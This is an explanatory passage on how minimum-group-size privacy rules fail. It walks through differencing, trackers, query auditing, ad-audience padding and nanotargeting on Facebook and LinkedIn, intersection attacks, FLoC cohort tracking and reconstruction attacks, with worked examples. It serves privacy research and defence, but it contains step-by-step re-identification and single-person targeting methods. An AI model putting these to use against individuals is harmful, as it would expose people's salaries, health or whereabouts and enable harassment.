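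Ordinary tables of counts have the same problem. In an example from the Government Analysis Function's guidance on administrative data, a table of women claiming benefits in a small area includes twelve aged 25 to 49. All twelve claim housing benefit, and none claims sickness or child benefit. The row would satisfy even CMS's rule, because twelve is more than ten and zeros are allowed. But anyone who knows that a woman of that age is in the table can tell from the zeros that she claims housing benefit. sdcTools' *Frequency tables* calls this kind of disclosure "a much neglected threat". The threat is less serious in a small survey, where a zero may only mean that the survey missed the people concerned.

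Attribute disclosure can also harm people the attacker is wrong about. If 95% of a group have AIDS, an employer or neighbour may assume that everyone in the group has it, including the 5% who don't. Those people's records are well hidden in the group, but they would be better off if the attacker could find the records and see that they don't have AIDS.

An operator can protect identities by counting the people in a group, but to protect facts about them it must also examine the values they share. It has to decide which attributes are sensitive and which values are too similar, for example whether gastritis and stomach cancer should count as different diagnoses. These decisions require judgements about harm that a simple minimum group size does not.

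## Differencing: subtracting one permitted answer from another

In the toy company, 25 engineers, 24 men and one woman, are aged 45 to 59. A manager asks the personnel system for the average salary of all 25 and gets 71,000 dollars, then asks for the average of the 24 men and gets 70,500. Both groups are well above the floor of ten. But the salaries of all 25 add up to 1,775,000 dollars (25 × 71,000) and those of the men to 1,692,000 (24 × 70,500), so the woman must earn the difference, 83,000 dollars.

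This is differencing, which means learning about one person by subtracting two permitted answers whose groups differ only by that person. It also exposes Dana, because the 12 people in Finance earn $708,000 in total and the 11 men among them earn $638,000, which leaves $70,000 for her. A floor of 20 would block this subtraction, because the system would no longer answer questions about Finance. But even with a floor of 100, the manager could still expose the engineer by asking about the whole company and then about everyone except the engineer.

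The manager may need to describe only one group and ask about it at two different times. If the 80 engineers earn an average of 66,000 dollars in May, and 81 earn an average of 66,200 in June after one person joins, the newcomer earns 82,200, assuming nobody else's pay changed.

Rounding helps somewhat. If the system rounded averages to the nearest 1,000 dollars, the manager's estimate of the woman's salary could be wrong by up to 24,500 dollars, because multiplying the averages by 25 and 24 also multiplies their rounding errors. The manager could narrow the range of possible salaries by repeating the subtraction with other pairs of groups that differ only by her.

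### Capping the largest group

Asking about everyone except one person is as revealing as asking about that person, so a system might refuse very large groups as well as very small ones. The toy company could answer only for groups of 10 to 190 people. This wouldn't stop the attack on the engineer, which uses groups of 25 and 24 people. A more general method can get around the cap for any group.

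Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), considered a database of n people that gives totals only for groups of between k and n − k members. They defined a general tracker as any group T with at least 2k and at most n − 2k members. Let q(C) be the total for a group C that is too small for the system to answer. An attacker can calculate it as follows:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − [q(T) + q(not T)]

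"C or T" means everyone who belongs to C, to T or to both. Together, the first two groups on the right include everyone in the database once and the members of C a second time. The last two groups add up to the whole database, so subtracting them leaves only C. The limits on the size of T ensure that the system answers all four questions.

Their example has 12 university employees and k = 2, so the system answers queries only about groups of 2 to 10 people. The attacker wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. A tracker must have between 4 and 8 members, so the attacker can use the group of seven men.

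| Group | People | Total salaries (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or Dodd | 8 | 119,000 |
| Women, or Dodd | 5 | 90,000 |
| Men | 7 | 104,000 |
| Women | 5 | 90,000 |

The first two totals add up to $209,000 and the last two to $194,000, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. The salaries date from the 1970s.

Jan Schlörer of the University of Ulm had already described an individual tracker, which works like the manager's attack on the engineer and requires a new pair of groups for each target. A general tracker works for everyone in the database and is easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Schlörer's finding that if each attribute's values are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers. In the toy company, any group of 20 to 180 people qualifies, including Engineering, Sales, Operations, all the men or all the women.

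To rule out general trackers, k has to be more than a quarter of n. The toy company could then answer only for groups of 51 to 149, so Engineering and Sales would be the only departments with an average. Even then, a variant that uses two trackers, one inside the other, works until k exceeds a third of n, which raises the minimum group size to 67 and leaves only Engineering. Individual trackers usually still exist under limits this strict. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't provide exact statistics for any group a user chooses while keeping every record secret.

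### Two towns and two trades

Statistical agencies mostly publish fixed tables, so readers can't choose the groups, but they can still combine the totals. Dwork extends the example of the county with two breweries to show this. The county now has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The attacker owns none of these businesses and so has no figures of their own to subtract. With invented numbers of employees, the full table might be:

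| | Brewery | Bottling company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| South Bend | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 70 |

The agency coarsens the data by publishing only the totals for each town and each trade. If every business has at least one employee, a reader can work out from these totals that the North Bend brewery has between 23 and 41, but can't narrow the range further.

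One more total is enough to give the exact number. In Dwork's example, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are publicly owned. Suppose the agency also reports that publicly owned businesses in these trades have 38 employees in total. Subtracting the bottling total from the North Bend total gives 42 − 20 = 22. The North Bend bottling company is in both totals and cancels out, so the North Bend brewery has 22 more employees than the South Bend bottling company. Together they have 38, so the brewery has 30 and the South Bend bottling company has 8. The other two figures follow by subtraction.

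Each of these totals covers only two businesses, so the usual minimum of three would have blocked them. But totals for larger groups can be combined in the same way. If an agency published four totals, each leaving out a different one of the four businesses, a reader could add them up and divide by three to get the overall total of 70. Subtracting any of the four published totals from 70 would give the figure for the business it left out.

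Dwork constructed the example to argue against the June 2026 order on US statistics, and it doesn't show how often real tables have this flaw. But it demonstrates that an agency has to consider every other total that covers some of the same businesses before it can judge whether a total is safe to publish.

### Facebook's rounded estimates

Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting* (2018), tested how well rounded audience sizes prevented differencing on Facebook. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information, such as an email address.)

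In early 2017, researchers collected Facebook's estimates for more than 58,000 combinations of uploaded lists and targeting criteria. The estimates were never lower than 20. Those up to 1,000 were multiples of 10, and those above 1,000 were multiples of larger numbers. Asking for the same estimate 1,000 times in a row always gave the same answer, so Facebook was apparently rounding the true number without adding randomness.

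Rounding hides one person's presence in most audiences, but not in an audience at the edge of a rounding step. If a platform rounds to the nearest ten, it shows 64 people as 60 and 65 people as 70. An attacker who has found an audience of 64 can add one person and see whether the estimate changes. Facebook's minimum of 20 didn't prevent this, because advertisers could add a one-person list to a large audience, or exclude it, and every estimate they saw still covered at least 20 people.

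The researchers used this method to find out who had visited a website. They recruited 40 friends and relatives and asked half of them to visit a page containing Facebook's tracking code, which added visitors to an audience. The researchers combined this audience with others until the total was just above a rounding step, then excluded one volunteer. If the estimated size dropped, that volunteer had visited the page. They were right about all 20 people who had not visited and 18 of the 20 who had. The other two had browser extensions that blocked the tracking code, so Facebook had no record of their visits. The sample was small, but Facebook's rounding was so regular that there is little reason to think the method would have done worse on strangers who used Facebook daily.

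They also found a way to get a person's phone number from an email address. Facebook counted each person once, so adding a phone number to a list didn't increase the count if the list already included its owner's email address. The researchers could work out the target's phone number digit by digit by testing lists of numbers that shared a particular digit. An attacker didn't have to buy an ad, and the target had no way of noticing.

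Venkatadri and colleagues proposed that Facebook count identifiers instead of people, so that an email address and a phone number would always count as two, even if they belonged to the same person. Facebook adopted a variant of this, but its rounded estimates could still leak information. According to MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences*, the team at Northeastern University found that an advertiser could add one person to a list at the edge of a rounding step, apply a targeting criterion and watch whether the estimate changed. AdExchanger's *Facebook is reinstating reach estimates in custom audiences* reported that this could reveal the person's gender, country or any of more than 1,000 other attributes. Facebook suspended the estimates for uploaded lists in March 2018 and brought them back later, after a further fix.

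An advertiser could do something similar with the short exclusion lists that OpenAI now accepts, but only if it also had an estimate or a report that one person could visibly change.

### Withholding a second figure

The toy company's salary table withholds the average for the eight people in Legal, but readers can calculate it from the other figures. The company's 200 employees earn an average of 56,700 dollars, or 11,340,000 in total, and the other four departments account for 10,748,000 of that. That leaves 592,000 for Legal, or 74,000 per person.

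The standard defence is complementary suppression, the withholding of additional figures so that nobody can recover the first one by subtraction. If the company also withholds the average for Finance, readers learn only that the 20 people in the two departments earn 65,000 dollars on average. In a table with totals for both rows and columns, each affected row and column needs at least two blanks, so hiding one figure usually means withholding four. Readers may still calculate a range for a withheld figure, as they could for the North Bend brewery, so the agency has to check that the range is wide enough.

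Cell suppression is one of the dominant methods for protecting business data, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025). But the June 2026 order, whose text Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, permits suppression only if coarsening is illegal or would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. The order has already delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey indefinitely, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

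Complementary suppression works best when an agency knows in advance everything it will publish. It can't protect the personnel system, because managers choose their own groups. A manager could ask for the average of Legal and Operations together (48 people), then for Operations alone (40 people), and subtract. Suppressed counts in data on AI usage can have the same weakness (discussed in the section on minimum cluster sizes).

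### Limiting overlap

A system could refuse to answer questions about any group that overlaps too much with an earlier one. To do so, it needs a record of its past answers. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton found in *Secure Databases* (1979) that the access controls of their time kept no such record.

An overlap limit forces an attacker to request more totals. Suppose every group must have at least ten people and no two groups may share more than one person. Any total that includes the target also includes at least nine colleagues, whose salaries the attacker has to cancel out using other totals. Each of those other totals can include at most one of the nine, so the attacker needs at least ten totals altogether. With a minimum group size of k and a maximum overlap of r, the attacker needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r totals.

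Asking ten questions is easy, especially for software (the section on AI agents covers systems that do the subtraction themselves). The limit would hinder honest users much more. After answering a question about Engineering, the system would have to refuse the average for the whole company, and also the average for all women, because 24 of the women are engineers. The limit would not have stopped the reader in Dwork's example, where no two of the five totals share more than one business.

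### Difference checks in advertising data

Google's Ads Data Hub is a "clean room", a system in which advertisers can analyse detailed records about ads and the people who saw them but receive only aggregated results. One of its protections compares each new result with the customer's earlier ones. Google's *Difference checks* gives the example of a campaign that had 400 users in one result and 401 in the next. Google removes the second figure because it differs from the first by only one user. If a result's total is too close to an earlier total, Google removes the entire result.

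These checks depend on which users are in each group as well as how many. Two groups of 400 with no users in common are safe to release, but two groups that share most of their users may not be, even if they come from different campaigns.

The checks also block many harmless queries. A customer who runs the same report twice may lose rows the second time because a few more people saw the ad in between. Google therefore advises customers not to run several queries on the current day's data. It also offers to combine the removed rows into one, so that two campaigns with 45 and 6 users, each below the minimum of 50, can be reported together as 51.

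Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* now describes difference checks as a "legacy alternative" to adding random noise, and warns that they often remove a lot of data unpredictably. Google requires about 50 users per row with difference checks but only about 20 with noise. It apparently considers a small group with noise at least as safe as a larger one without it, for reasons the section on differential privacy explains. Comparing results in pairs can also miss an attack that combines three or more totals that are all very different from one another, as in the brewery example.

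### Query auditing

An auditor is a program that checks, before releasing each new answer, whether someone could combine it with the earlier answers to work out any individual's value. This is fairly easy for salary totals, because each total is an equation in which the salaries are the unknowns, and a computer can quickly tell whether the equations together determine any salary.

The check is much harder for facts that are either true or false. Suppose the system also records who has a loan from the company, and a manager asks how many people in a group of ten have one. If the answer is ten, the manager learns that all ten have loans, even though one equation is normally far too little to solve for ten unknowns. The auditor therefore has to consider which combinations of yes and no fit all the answers so far. With 200 employees there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Even deciding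 whether any combination fits a set of overlapping counts is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Good software can handle many practical cases, but an operator can't rely on it to finish before a user expects an answer.

A refusal can itself reveal the secret. Suppose the manager asks for the highest salary among the 25 engineers aged 45 to 59, and the system answers 83,000 dollars. The manager then asks for the highest salary among the 24 men. If a man also earns 83,000, the auditor can safely answer. If the men's highest salary is lower, the answer would show that the only woman earns 83,000, so the auditor refuses. But a manager who knows how the auditor works can draw the same conclusion from the refusal.

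The Facebook dashboard that accepted a list of one person leaked information in a similar way. Faizullabhoy and Korolova applied filters such as "single" or "lives with housemates". A panel showing pages the person liked stayed on the screen if the filter matched Facebook's data about the person, and disappeared if it didn't. For sexual orientation and life events, however, the panel disappeared for small audiences whether or not the person matched.

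An auditor can avoid this leak by deciding whether to refuse based only on the questions and its earlier answers, without looking at the answer to the new question. In the example of the engineers, it would have to refuse the second question every time, because one possible answer would expose the woman. This protects her, but the manager also loses the answer when it would have been harmless.

Auditing fails if the log is incomplete. If the system keeps a separate log for each user, one manager can ask about the 25 engineers and another about the 24 men among them, then compare answers, and neither log will contain anything suspicious. One person with two accounts can do the same. Google's difference checks use a customer's own past results, so they could presumably miss two customers who can query the same people and combine their results.

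With a shared log, the auditor would catch the two managers, but each user's questions would then restrict what everyone else can ask. In a company of 200, the auditor can release at most 199 salary totals that can't be calculated from one another, because 200 would reveal everyone's pay. A manager who asked enough idle questions could leave the payroll department without the answers it needs. The log also wouldn't record salaries that employees learn from each other, as when colleagues in Finance compare payslips.

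## Reaching one person through an audience that passes the count

An attacker who wants to contact one person can build an audience that the platform counts as large but in which only the target will see the ad. They don't need to subtract one total from another, as they would to learn a secret about the target.

Suppose a platform requires an uploaded list to match at least 100 accounts, and a man wants to reach a former partner who has blocked him. He uploads her email address with 99 others whose accounts nobody has opened for years. The list passes and the ad runs, but only she can see it. This tactic is called padding, and it can use any entries that are fake, inactive, ineligible or under the attacker's control. With k − 1 such entries, an attacker can target one person despite a minimum of k.

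An attacker can also single out the target without a list, by specifying location, job and interests until nobody else fits. Counting the people who fit would stop this, but researchers found that Facebook and LinkedIn both ran campaigns targeted this way.

### Padding a list

In 2018, when Facebook required an uploaded list to include at least 20 people, Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that an advertiser could pad a list to target one person. They combined the target with 19 people who used software that blocks Facebook's ads. Those 19 never saw the ad, so they added nothing to the cost for an advertiser paying per click. The researchers reused the same 19 names many times with different targets, without objection from Facebook.

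Facebook replied within four days to the researchers' report that its dashboard could describe a single user, and it fixed that flaw. It took two months to respond to their report on padding, described the system as "working as designed", and asked them how they thought it should work. They suggested a minimum of 500 to 1,000 and stricter rules about which accounts count towards it. Facebook apparently considered it a security flaw to reveal facts about one person, but not to let a stranger reach that person alone.

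A higher minimum makes this padding more work, because a minimum of 1,000 requires 999 accounts that won't see the ad. But an attacker who can filter the audience can pad it with ordinary accounts.

The marketer Brian Swichkow explained this in a postscript to a story on the website Mythos (2014). He had taken revenge on his roommate for an earlier prank by targeting him with Facebook ads, using an uploaded list that contained only the roommate's email address. Facebook still allowed lists of one person. Only people close to the roommate, a professional sword swallower, knew that he gagged on pills. Swichkow showed him an ad for a product that helped sword swallowers take pills, then paused it so that the roommate couldn't find it again. The campaign lasted three weeks and cost $1.70, and each ad was more personal than the last. The roommate became so anxious that he didn't want to answer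 an innocent question over the phone.

Facebook later introduced its minimum of 20. Swichkow added that an advertiser could still put one man on a list with 19 women and then show the ad only to men. Even if all 19 women used Facebook every day, the filter would keep them from seeing the ad.

The company Hawkers used the same method on Twitter to reach the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, according to one of its founders, whose account appears in *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII*. Hawkers wanted Ronaldo to know its brand before it approached him about working together. He was the only man on the company's list, and Hawkers limited the campaign to men. Twitter checked the size of the list but not how many people remained after the filter. A higher minimum would have been only a small obstacle, because Hawkers could have added more women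 who used Twitter to the list.

### An audience of friends

An attacker may be able to reach one person without removing everyone else from the audience. During the 2017 British election campaign, Labour Party staff allegedly used Facebook ads to deceive their leader, Jeremy Corbyn. The Drum's *Labour duped own leader with targeted Facebook ads, new book claims* (2018) reported the allegation from a book by Tom Baldwin, a former Labour communications director. According to the book, Corbyn's team wanted the party to spend heavily on projects such as voter registration ads, but the staff instead spent about £5,000 to show the ads to Corbyn's circle and some journalists and bloggers. An unnamed campaigner told Baldwin that when Corbyn's people saw the ads, "they thought it must be there for everyone".

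The evidence is secondhand, and the press reports disagree about the motive. The Outline's *Facebook ad micro-targeting can manipulate individual politicians* reported that the staff considered the ads a waste of money, while PoliticsHome's *Labour HQ 'spent £5,000 tricking Jeremy Corbyn' in Facebook ad ruse* reported that the staff found the ads too left-wing. According to LabourList's *Party staff under fire as Corbynites demand answers* (2018), thousands of party members signed an open letter that asked, among other things, whether the story was true.

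If the story was true, the staff may not have needed to pad the audience. The Outline noted that Facebook's tool required at least a couple of dozen people, and Corbyn's aides and sympathetic journalists could have made up that number. A minimum audience size is supposed to ensure that people outside the attacker's control also see the ad and might question it. In this case, those people would have made the deception more convincing, because anyone who asked a colleague about the ads would have heard that the colleague had seen them too.

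### Counting the people who can see the ad

A platform can defend against filters by counting the audience again after applying them. González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, recommended that Facebook refuse any campaign whose final audience contained fewer than 1,000 active users, and never set the limit below 100. Under that rule, Swichkow's list of 19 women and one man would count as one person once the advertiser selected men.

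OpenAI's 2026 documentation mentions recounting an audience only after exclusions are applied, while Google counts only recently active users. Google's rule prevents padding with abandoned accounts, but the people in Faizullabhoy and Korolova's experiment had blocked the ad, so they could have used Facebook daily without ever seeing it. An attacker can also keep fake accounts active by using them. In 2018, Twitter excluded accounts it classified as spam from uploaded lists, but this works only if the platform recognises the fake accounts.

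A platform could instead count the people whose screens display the ad. This would exclude inactive users, ineligible users and people with ad blockers, but not an attacker's own accounts. The first person would see the ad while the count was still zero, unless the platform held the ad back until enough different people had been due to see it. None of the advertising platforms discussed above documents such a check for uploaded lists.

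### How many traits make a person unique

Even an accurate count of a list doesn't protect people if advertisers can reach them by description and the platform doesn't count those audiences. The number of traits required can be estimated in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits, because halving 8 billion 33 times leaves roughly one person:

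log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 32.9

A trait shared by a fraction p of the population gives log₂(1/p) bits of information about who someone is. A trait that 1% of people have gives 6.6 bits, and five such traits give 33.2 bits if they are independent.

Even then, other people may fit the description. Five independent traits, each shared by 1% of people, match an average of 8 billion × 0.01⁵ = 0.8 people besides the target, so the chance that the target is the only match is about 45%. A sixth such trait reduces the average to 0.008 and raises the chance to 99%.

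Real traits aren't independent. Suppose 60% of nurses work in hospitals. If an attacker has already selected nurses, "works in a hospital" adds only 0.7 bits, however rare hospital workers are in the whole population. Unusual combinations add more information. If one person in 1,000 has a pilot's licence but only one nurse in 10,000 does, the licence adds 13 bits about a nurse instead of the usual 10.

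An attacker who knows the target can often guess which combination of traits is unique to them without calculating anything. González-Cabañas and colleagues describe an early case on Facebook. In 2009, the marketer Dave Kerpen aimed an ad at married 31-year-old women in New York who worked for the company Likeable Media. In it he wrote to his wife that he loved her and would soon be home from Texas, and the ad reached her.

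In 2010, Korolova reached a friend with a Facebook ad campaign by specifying her sex, employer and college, knowing that no other woman at that workplace had attended the college. She then ran the campaign again with a different age each time. Facebook showed only one of these ads to anybody, so Korolova learned her friend's age even though Facebook had released no statistic for anyone to subtract. Korolova reports that Facebook responded by refusing campaigns with audiences of fewer than 20 people, but the later experiments suggest that this limit didn't last.

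### Facebook interests

González-Cabañas and colleagues measured how many of a person's interests were needed to identify them uniquely on Facebook. Facebook infers interests such as "Italian food" from what users do on and off its service, and lets advertisers select people by interest. The researchers had the interest lists of 2,390 volunteers who had installed their browser extension. Half the volunteers had at least 426 interests.

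For each volunteer, the researchers asked Facebook how many people shared one of these interests, then two, and so on up to 25, the most Facebook allowed in one audience. The estimates, from January 2017, covered 1.5 billion users in 50 countries. Facebook never reported fewer than 20 people, so they fitted a curve to the audience sizes and extended it down to one.

A person's four rarest interests would make them unique on Facebook with an estimated probability of 90%. With interests chosen at random from the person's list, it would take an estimated 12 for a 50% chance of being unique and 22 for a 90% chance. The volunteers in the study weren't a random sample of Facebook users, and at least 1,949 of them were men.

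These numbers are much higher than a simple calculation suggests. The median interest in the data belonged to 418,530 people, or about one user in 3,600. If interests were independent, three that rare would supply 35 bits, but picking one person out of 1.5 billion takes only about 30. One reason for the difference is that interests overlap. For example, people who like a band often like its singer too. Another is that an interest drawn from somebody's list is likely to be popular, because popular interests appear on more lists. The study doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

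In October and November 2020, the researchers tested the estimates with 21 real campaigns, seven aimed at each of three of the paper's authors. They used random interests and set no geographical limit, so any of Facebook's 2.8 billion users could have received the ads. The table shows how many people each campaign reached.

| Interests used | Aimed at author 1 | Aimed at author 2 | Aimed at author 3 |
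|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,824 | 89,328 | 39,520 |
| 7 | 2,992 | 1,843 | 2,221 |
| 9 | 743 | 1,152 | 749 |
| 12 | 152 | 201 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the 21 campaigns reached only the intended author, including eight of the nine that used 18 or more interests. The researchers confirmed each success with Facebook's report, a screenshot of the ad and a record of the author's click. The campaigns targeted only three people, which is a small sample, but the results fit the estimates well.

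The nine successful campaigns cost a total of €0.12, and three of them were free. The whole experiment cost about €305, nearly all of it spent on ads that other people also saw. Price therefore does not deter an attacker, because a more precise campaign shows fewer ads and costs less. An attacker might have to wait, however, since the first ad took from 44 minutes to 32 hours of running time to appear.

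Facebook had a minimum of 1,000 at the time, but it applied only to the audience size shown to advertisers. Campaigns could still run with smaller audiences. Facebook once warned the researchers that an audience was too narrow. After they replaced one interest, the warning disappeared and the ad reached only its target. A few days after the experiment, Facebook closed their advertising account without giving a reason, but they had also used it for other research that sent Facebook large numbers of queries.

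The researchers recommended that Facebook allow fewer than nine interests per audience. An advertising company told them that fewer than 1% of campaigns were likely to use more than that, so the cap would barely affect honest advertisers. But the researchers estimated that a person's four rarest interests are enough to single them out, so the cap would mainly stop attackers who don't know which of the target's interests are unusual. Attackers could also still add age, town or employer. A minimum size for the final audience is a better defence because it applies to any combination of traits. The researchers' campaigns ran in 2020, and the results don't show whether Facebook would accept the same campaigns in 2026.

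### Public profiles on LinkedIn

A person's Facebook interests aren't public, so an attacker has to infer them (the section on AI agents covers how much easier software makes this). On LinkedIn, any member can look up another's location and professional skills, and advertisers could target ads by both. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII*, by several of the same researchers, tested whether these facts were enough to reach one person.

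They collected the skills of 3,352 members and estimated uniqueness among LinkedIn's 970 million users in much the same way. Location and a person's five rarest skills were enough for a 75% chance of being unique. With randomly chosen skills instead, it took 13 skills for a 75% chance and 21 for a 90% chance. Among members who listed any skills, the median number listed was 15.

The researchers then ran 15 campaigns aimed at three of the paper's authors, targeting each by location and 7 to 19 random skills. Twelve reached only the intended person, including all nine that used at least 13 skills. The successful campaigns cost between $0.10 and $0.69 each, and usually showed the target the ad about once a day.

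They concluded that an attacker could have singled out at least a quarter of a billion members with 95% probability. This estimate is probably too high, because they seem to have measured the share of people with long skill lists only among members who list skills, then applied it to everyone on LinkedIn. About a quarter of the profiles collected listed no skills. Correcting for this would still leave more than 190 million people.

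On LinkedIn, an ad can have advantages over a direct message. LinkedIn charges for messages to people outside a member's contacts, and about 10% of the 120 prominent members whom the researchers checked had turned messaging off. Of the same 120, 94 listed at least 13 skills, enough for a good chance of reaching them with an ad. People are also often wary of messages from strangers, whereas someone who sees an ad has little reason to suspect that nobody else can see it.

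LinkedIn's rules already required an audience of at least 300 members, but only its advertising page enforced this, by disabling the button that launched a campaign. The researchers could re-enable the button in their own browser and launch campaigns to smaller audiences, because LinkedIn's servers didn't check the audience size again.

The researchers reported the problem in April 2023. The company that screened such reports for LinkedIn rejected it as out of scope because exploiting it required manipulating people. The method still worked in July, but by November LinkedIn was holding back campaigns with small audiences, giving them the status "audience too small", even if someone had re-enabled the button. The researchers found no way to activate such a campaign without changing its audience.

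LinkedIn's fix stops an advertiser from defining an audience of one, but the advertiser can still include a chosen person in an audience of 300. Of the other 299, only those who use LinkedIn while the campaign is running can see the ad.

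## Composition: combining many releases that each respect the floor

Alice is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has visited two hospitals in the same city for the same illness. Each hospital publishes an anonymized table of its patients, the first 4-anonymous and the second 6-anonymous. Alice's employer knows her age, her ZIP code and that she went to both hospitals, so he can find her group in each table.

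| Table | Diagnoses in Alice's group |
|---|---|
| First hospital | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| Second hospital | AIDS, tuberculosis, tuberculosis, flu, cancer, cancer |

Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis.

The example comes from Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*. They call this an intersection attack because the employer keeps only the diagnoses that all of Alice's groups have in common. It is a failure of composition, the combined effect of several releases that each respect the rule. Differencing is another such failure, but it needs two nearly identical groups, whereas Alice's groups may share nobody but her. Both hospitals followed their rules, and the attack works even if neither knows that the other has published anything.

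Ganta and colleagues measured how often this attack works on two sets of census records, of 30,162 and 70,187 people, with occupation as the secret. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, and anonymized the samples separately with k = 5. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the smaller set and about 60% in the larger one. The larger set distinguished 247 occupations and the smaller one only 14, which probably explains much of the difference, since two groups are less likely to share an occupation by chance when there are many occupations. The attack left at most four possible occupations for more than 60% of the shared people in the smaller set and about 95% in the larger one.

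The experiment assumed that the attacker knew who was in both samples and could always find the right group. The second assumption fails for some anonymization methods. When a method published only each group's average attributes, choosing the group with the closest average was correct for about 70% of people.

ℓ-diversity and t-closeness reduced the exposure but didn't prevent it, because two diverse groups can still have only one value in common. They also made the groups much larger. In the larger set with k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to almost 450 under ℓ-diversity and almost 1,300 under t-closeness.

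A minimum group size can fail under composition even within a single dataset. Harvard and MIT published the records of 476,532 students who had taken their online courses on EdX. Experts had made the records 5-anonymous for 17 overlapping sets of quasi-identifiers, but treated each set separately. One set combined a student's gender, birth year and country with their enrolment and number of forum posts in a single course. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, combined the sets and found that 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique. Some students hadn't given their gender or birth year, which makes a match less certain, but 9,125 were unique whatever the missing entries were. Cohen then looked for 135 students on LinkedIn and, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%, identified three, all of whom had failed to complete a course.

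### A new cohort every week

Google's FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts) was meant to replace third-party cookies, which let advertising companies follow a person from one website to another. The Chrome browser would put each person in a cohort with people who had visited similar websites in the previous seven days, and websites could read only the cohort's label. In a 2021 trial that automatically included millions of Chrome users, each cohort had at least 2,000 members.

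But people's browsing changes, so their cohorts change too. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, illustrate the problem with six devices and a minimum cohort size of three:

| Device | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 |

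Each cohort has three members in every period. But after two periods, A is the only device with the sequence 1, 1 and F is the only one with 2, 2. After three, all six sequences are different. A tracking company with code on two websites could follow people without third-party cookies by recording the labels it sees on each site and matching the sequences.

Berke and Calacci tested this on a year of browsing data from more than 90,000 American devices. They divided the data into 305,312 four-week samples and computed new cohorts of at least 2,000 for each week. More than 50% of the samples had a unique sequence of cohorts after three weeks, and more than 95% did after four. With about 100 cohorts a week, there are about a million possible sequences after three weeks and 100 million after four, both more than the number of samples.

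A single label revealed much less. In the study, cohorts did not group people by race or income any more than chance would.

The risk could have been greater in real use. Google's trial had 33,872 cohorts, enough for more than 1.1 billion different sequences after two weeks. With a fixed minimum cohort size, adding users creates more cohorts, which makes each person easier to single out over time. But the researchers assumed that cohorts would be recomputed weekly, and Google never said how often it would do so. A tracker would also have to see the same person on both websites often enough to collect matching sequences.

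*The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) describes the concern that an attacker could isolate a user by padding the rest of their cohort with fake users.

Google cancelled FLoC in early 2022 with little explanation and proposed a system called Topics instead. PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails* reports that in October 2025 Google announced it would also retire Topics and most of its related advertising technologies, citing "low levels of adoption". Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, confirmed that Chrome will continue to let users choose whether to allow third-party cookies.

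### Statistics as equations

In an intersection attack, the attacker compares lists of possible values. An attacker who has only counts or totals can instead treat each one as an equation, as a query auditor does. Suppose five people live on a block, and an agency publishes how many of them receive disability benefits, but only for groups of at least three. A neighbour knows who is in each group.

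| Group | Members | Number receiving benefits |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | Ana, Bea, Cora, Dan, Ed | 2 |
| Women | Ana, Bea, Cora | 1 |
| Over 60 | Ana, Dan, Ed | 2 |
| Renters | Bea, Cora, Dan | 1 |

Let each person's initial stand for 1 if they receive benefits and 0 if they don't. The table then gives four equations:

A + B + C + D + E = 2

A + B + C = 1

A + D + E = 2

B + C + D = 1

Both recipients are over 60, so Bea and Cora, who are younger, receive no benefits. One woman receives benefits, so she must be Ana. One renter does, and that must be Dan, so Ed receives none. The neighbour has worked out everyone's status, even though every group has at least three members and no two groups differ by only one person. Four equations are enough because each unknown can only be 0 or 1, as with the company loans.

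This is reconstruction, which means recovering individual records by solving for data consistent with many published statistics. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that it can work even if every published count is slightly wrong. They considered a database of n people in which person i has a secret value dᵢ of 0 or 1. An attacker can choose any group q and receives an answer a(q) with an error of at most E:

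|a(q) − Σ dᵢ| ≤ E, where the sum covers everyone in q

If E is much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover almost all the secret values with a feasible amount of computation. To prevent this, the errors have to be at least on the order of √n.

The attacker looks for any list of zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within E. Suppose a list is wrong about m people. In a random group containing about half the database, its count will typically be off by around √m/2. If m is large, the list's counts for some of these groups will be too far from the published answers, and the attacker can rule it out. Any list that fits the answers for enough random groups must be right about nearly everyone.

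For a million people, √n is 1,000, so rounding counts to the nearest ten is far from enough, because it causes errors of at most five. A minimum group size doesn't help much either, because the random groups would have about 500,000 members each and would pass even a floor of 400,000.

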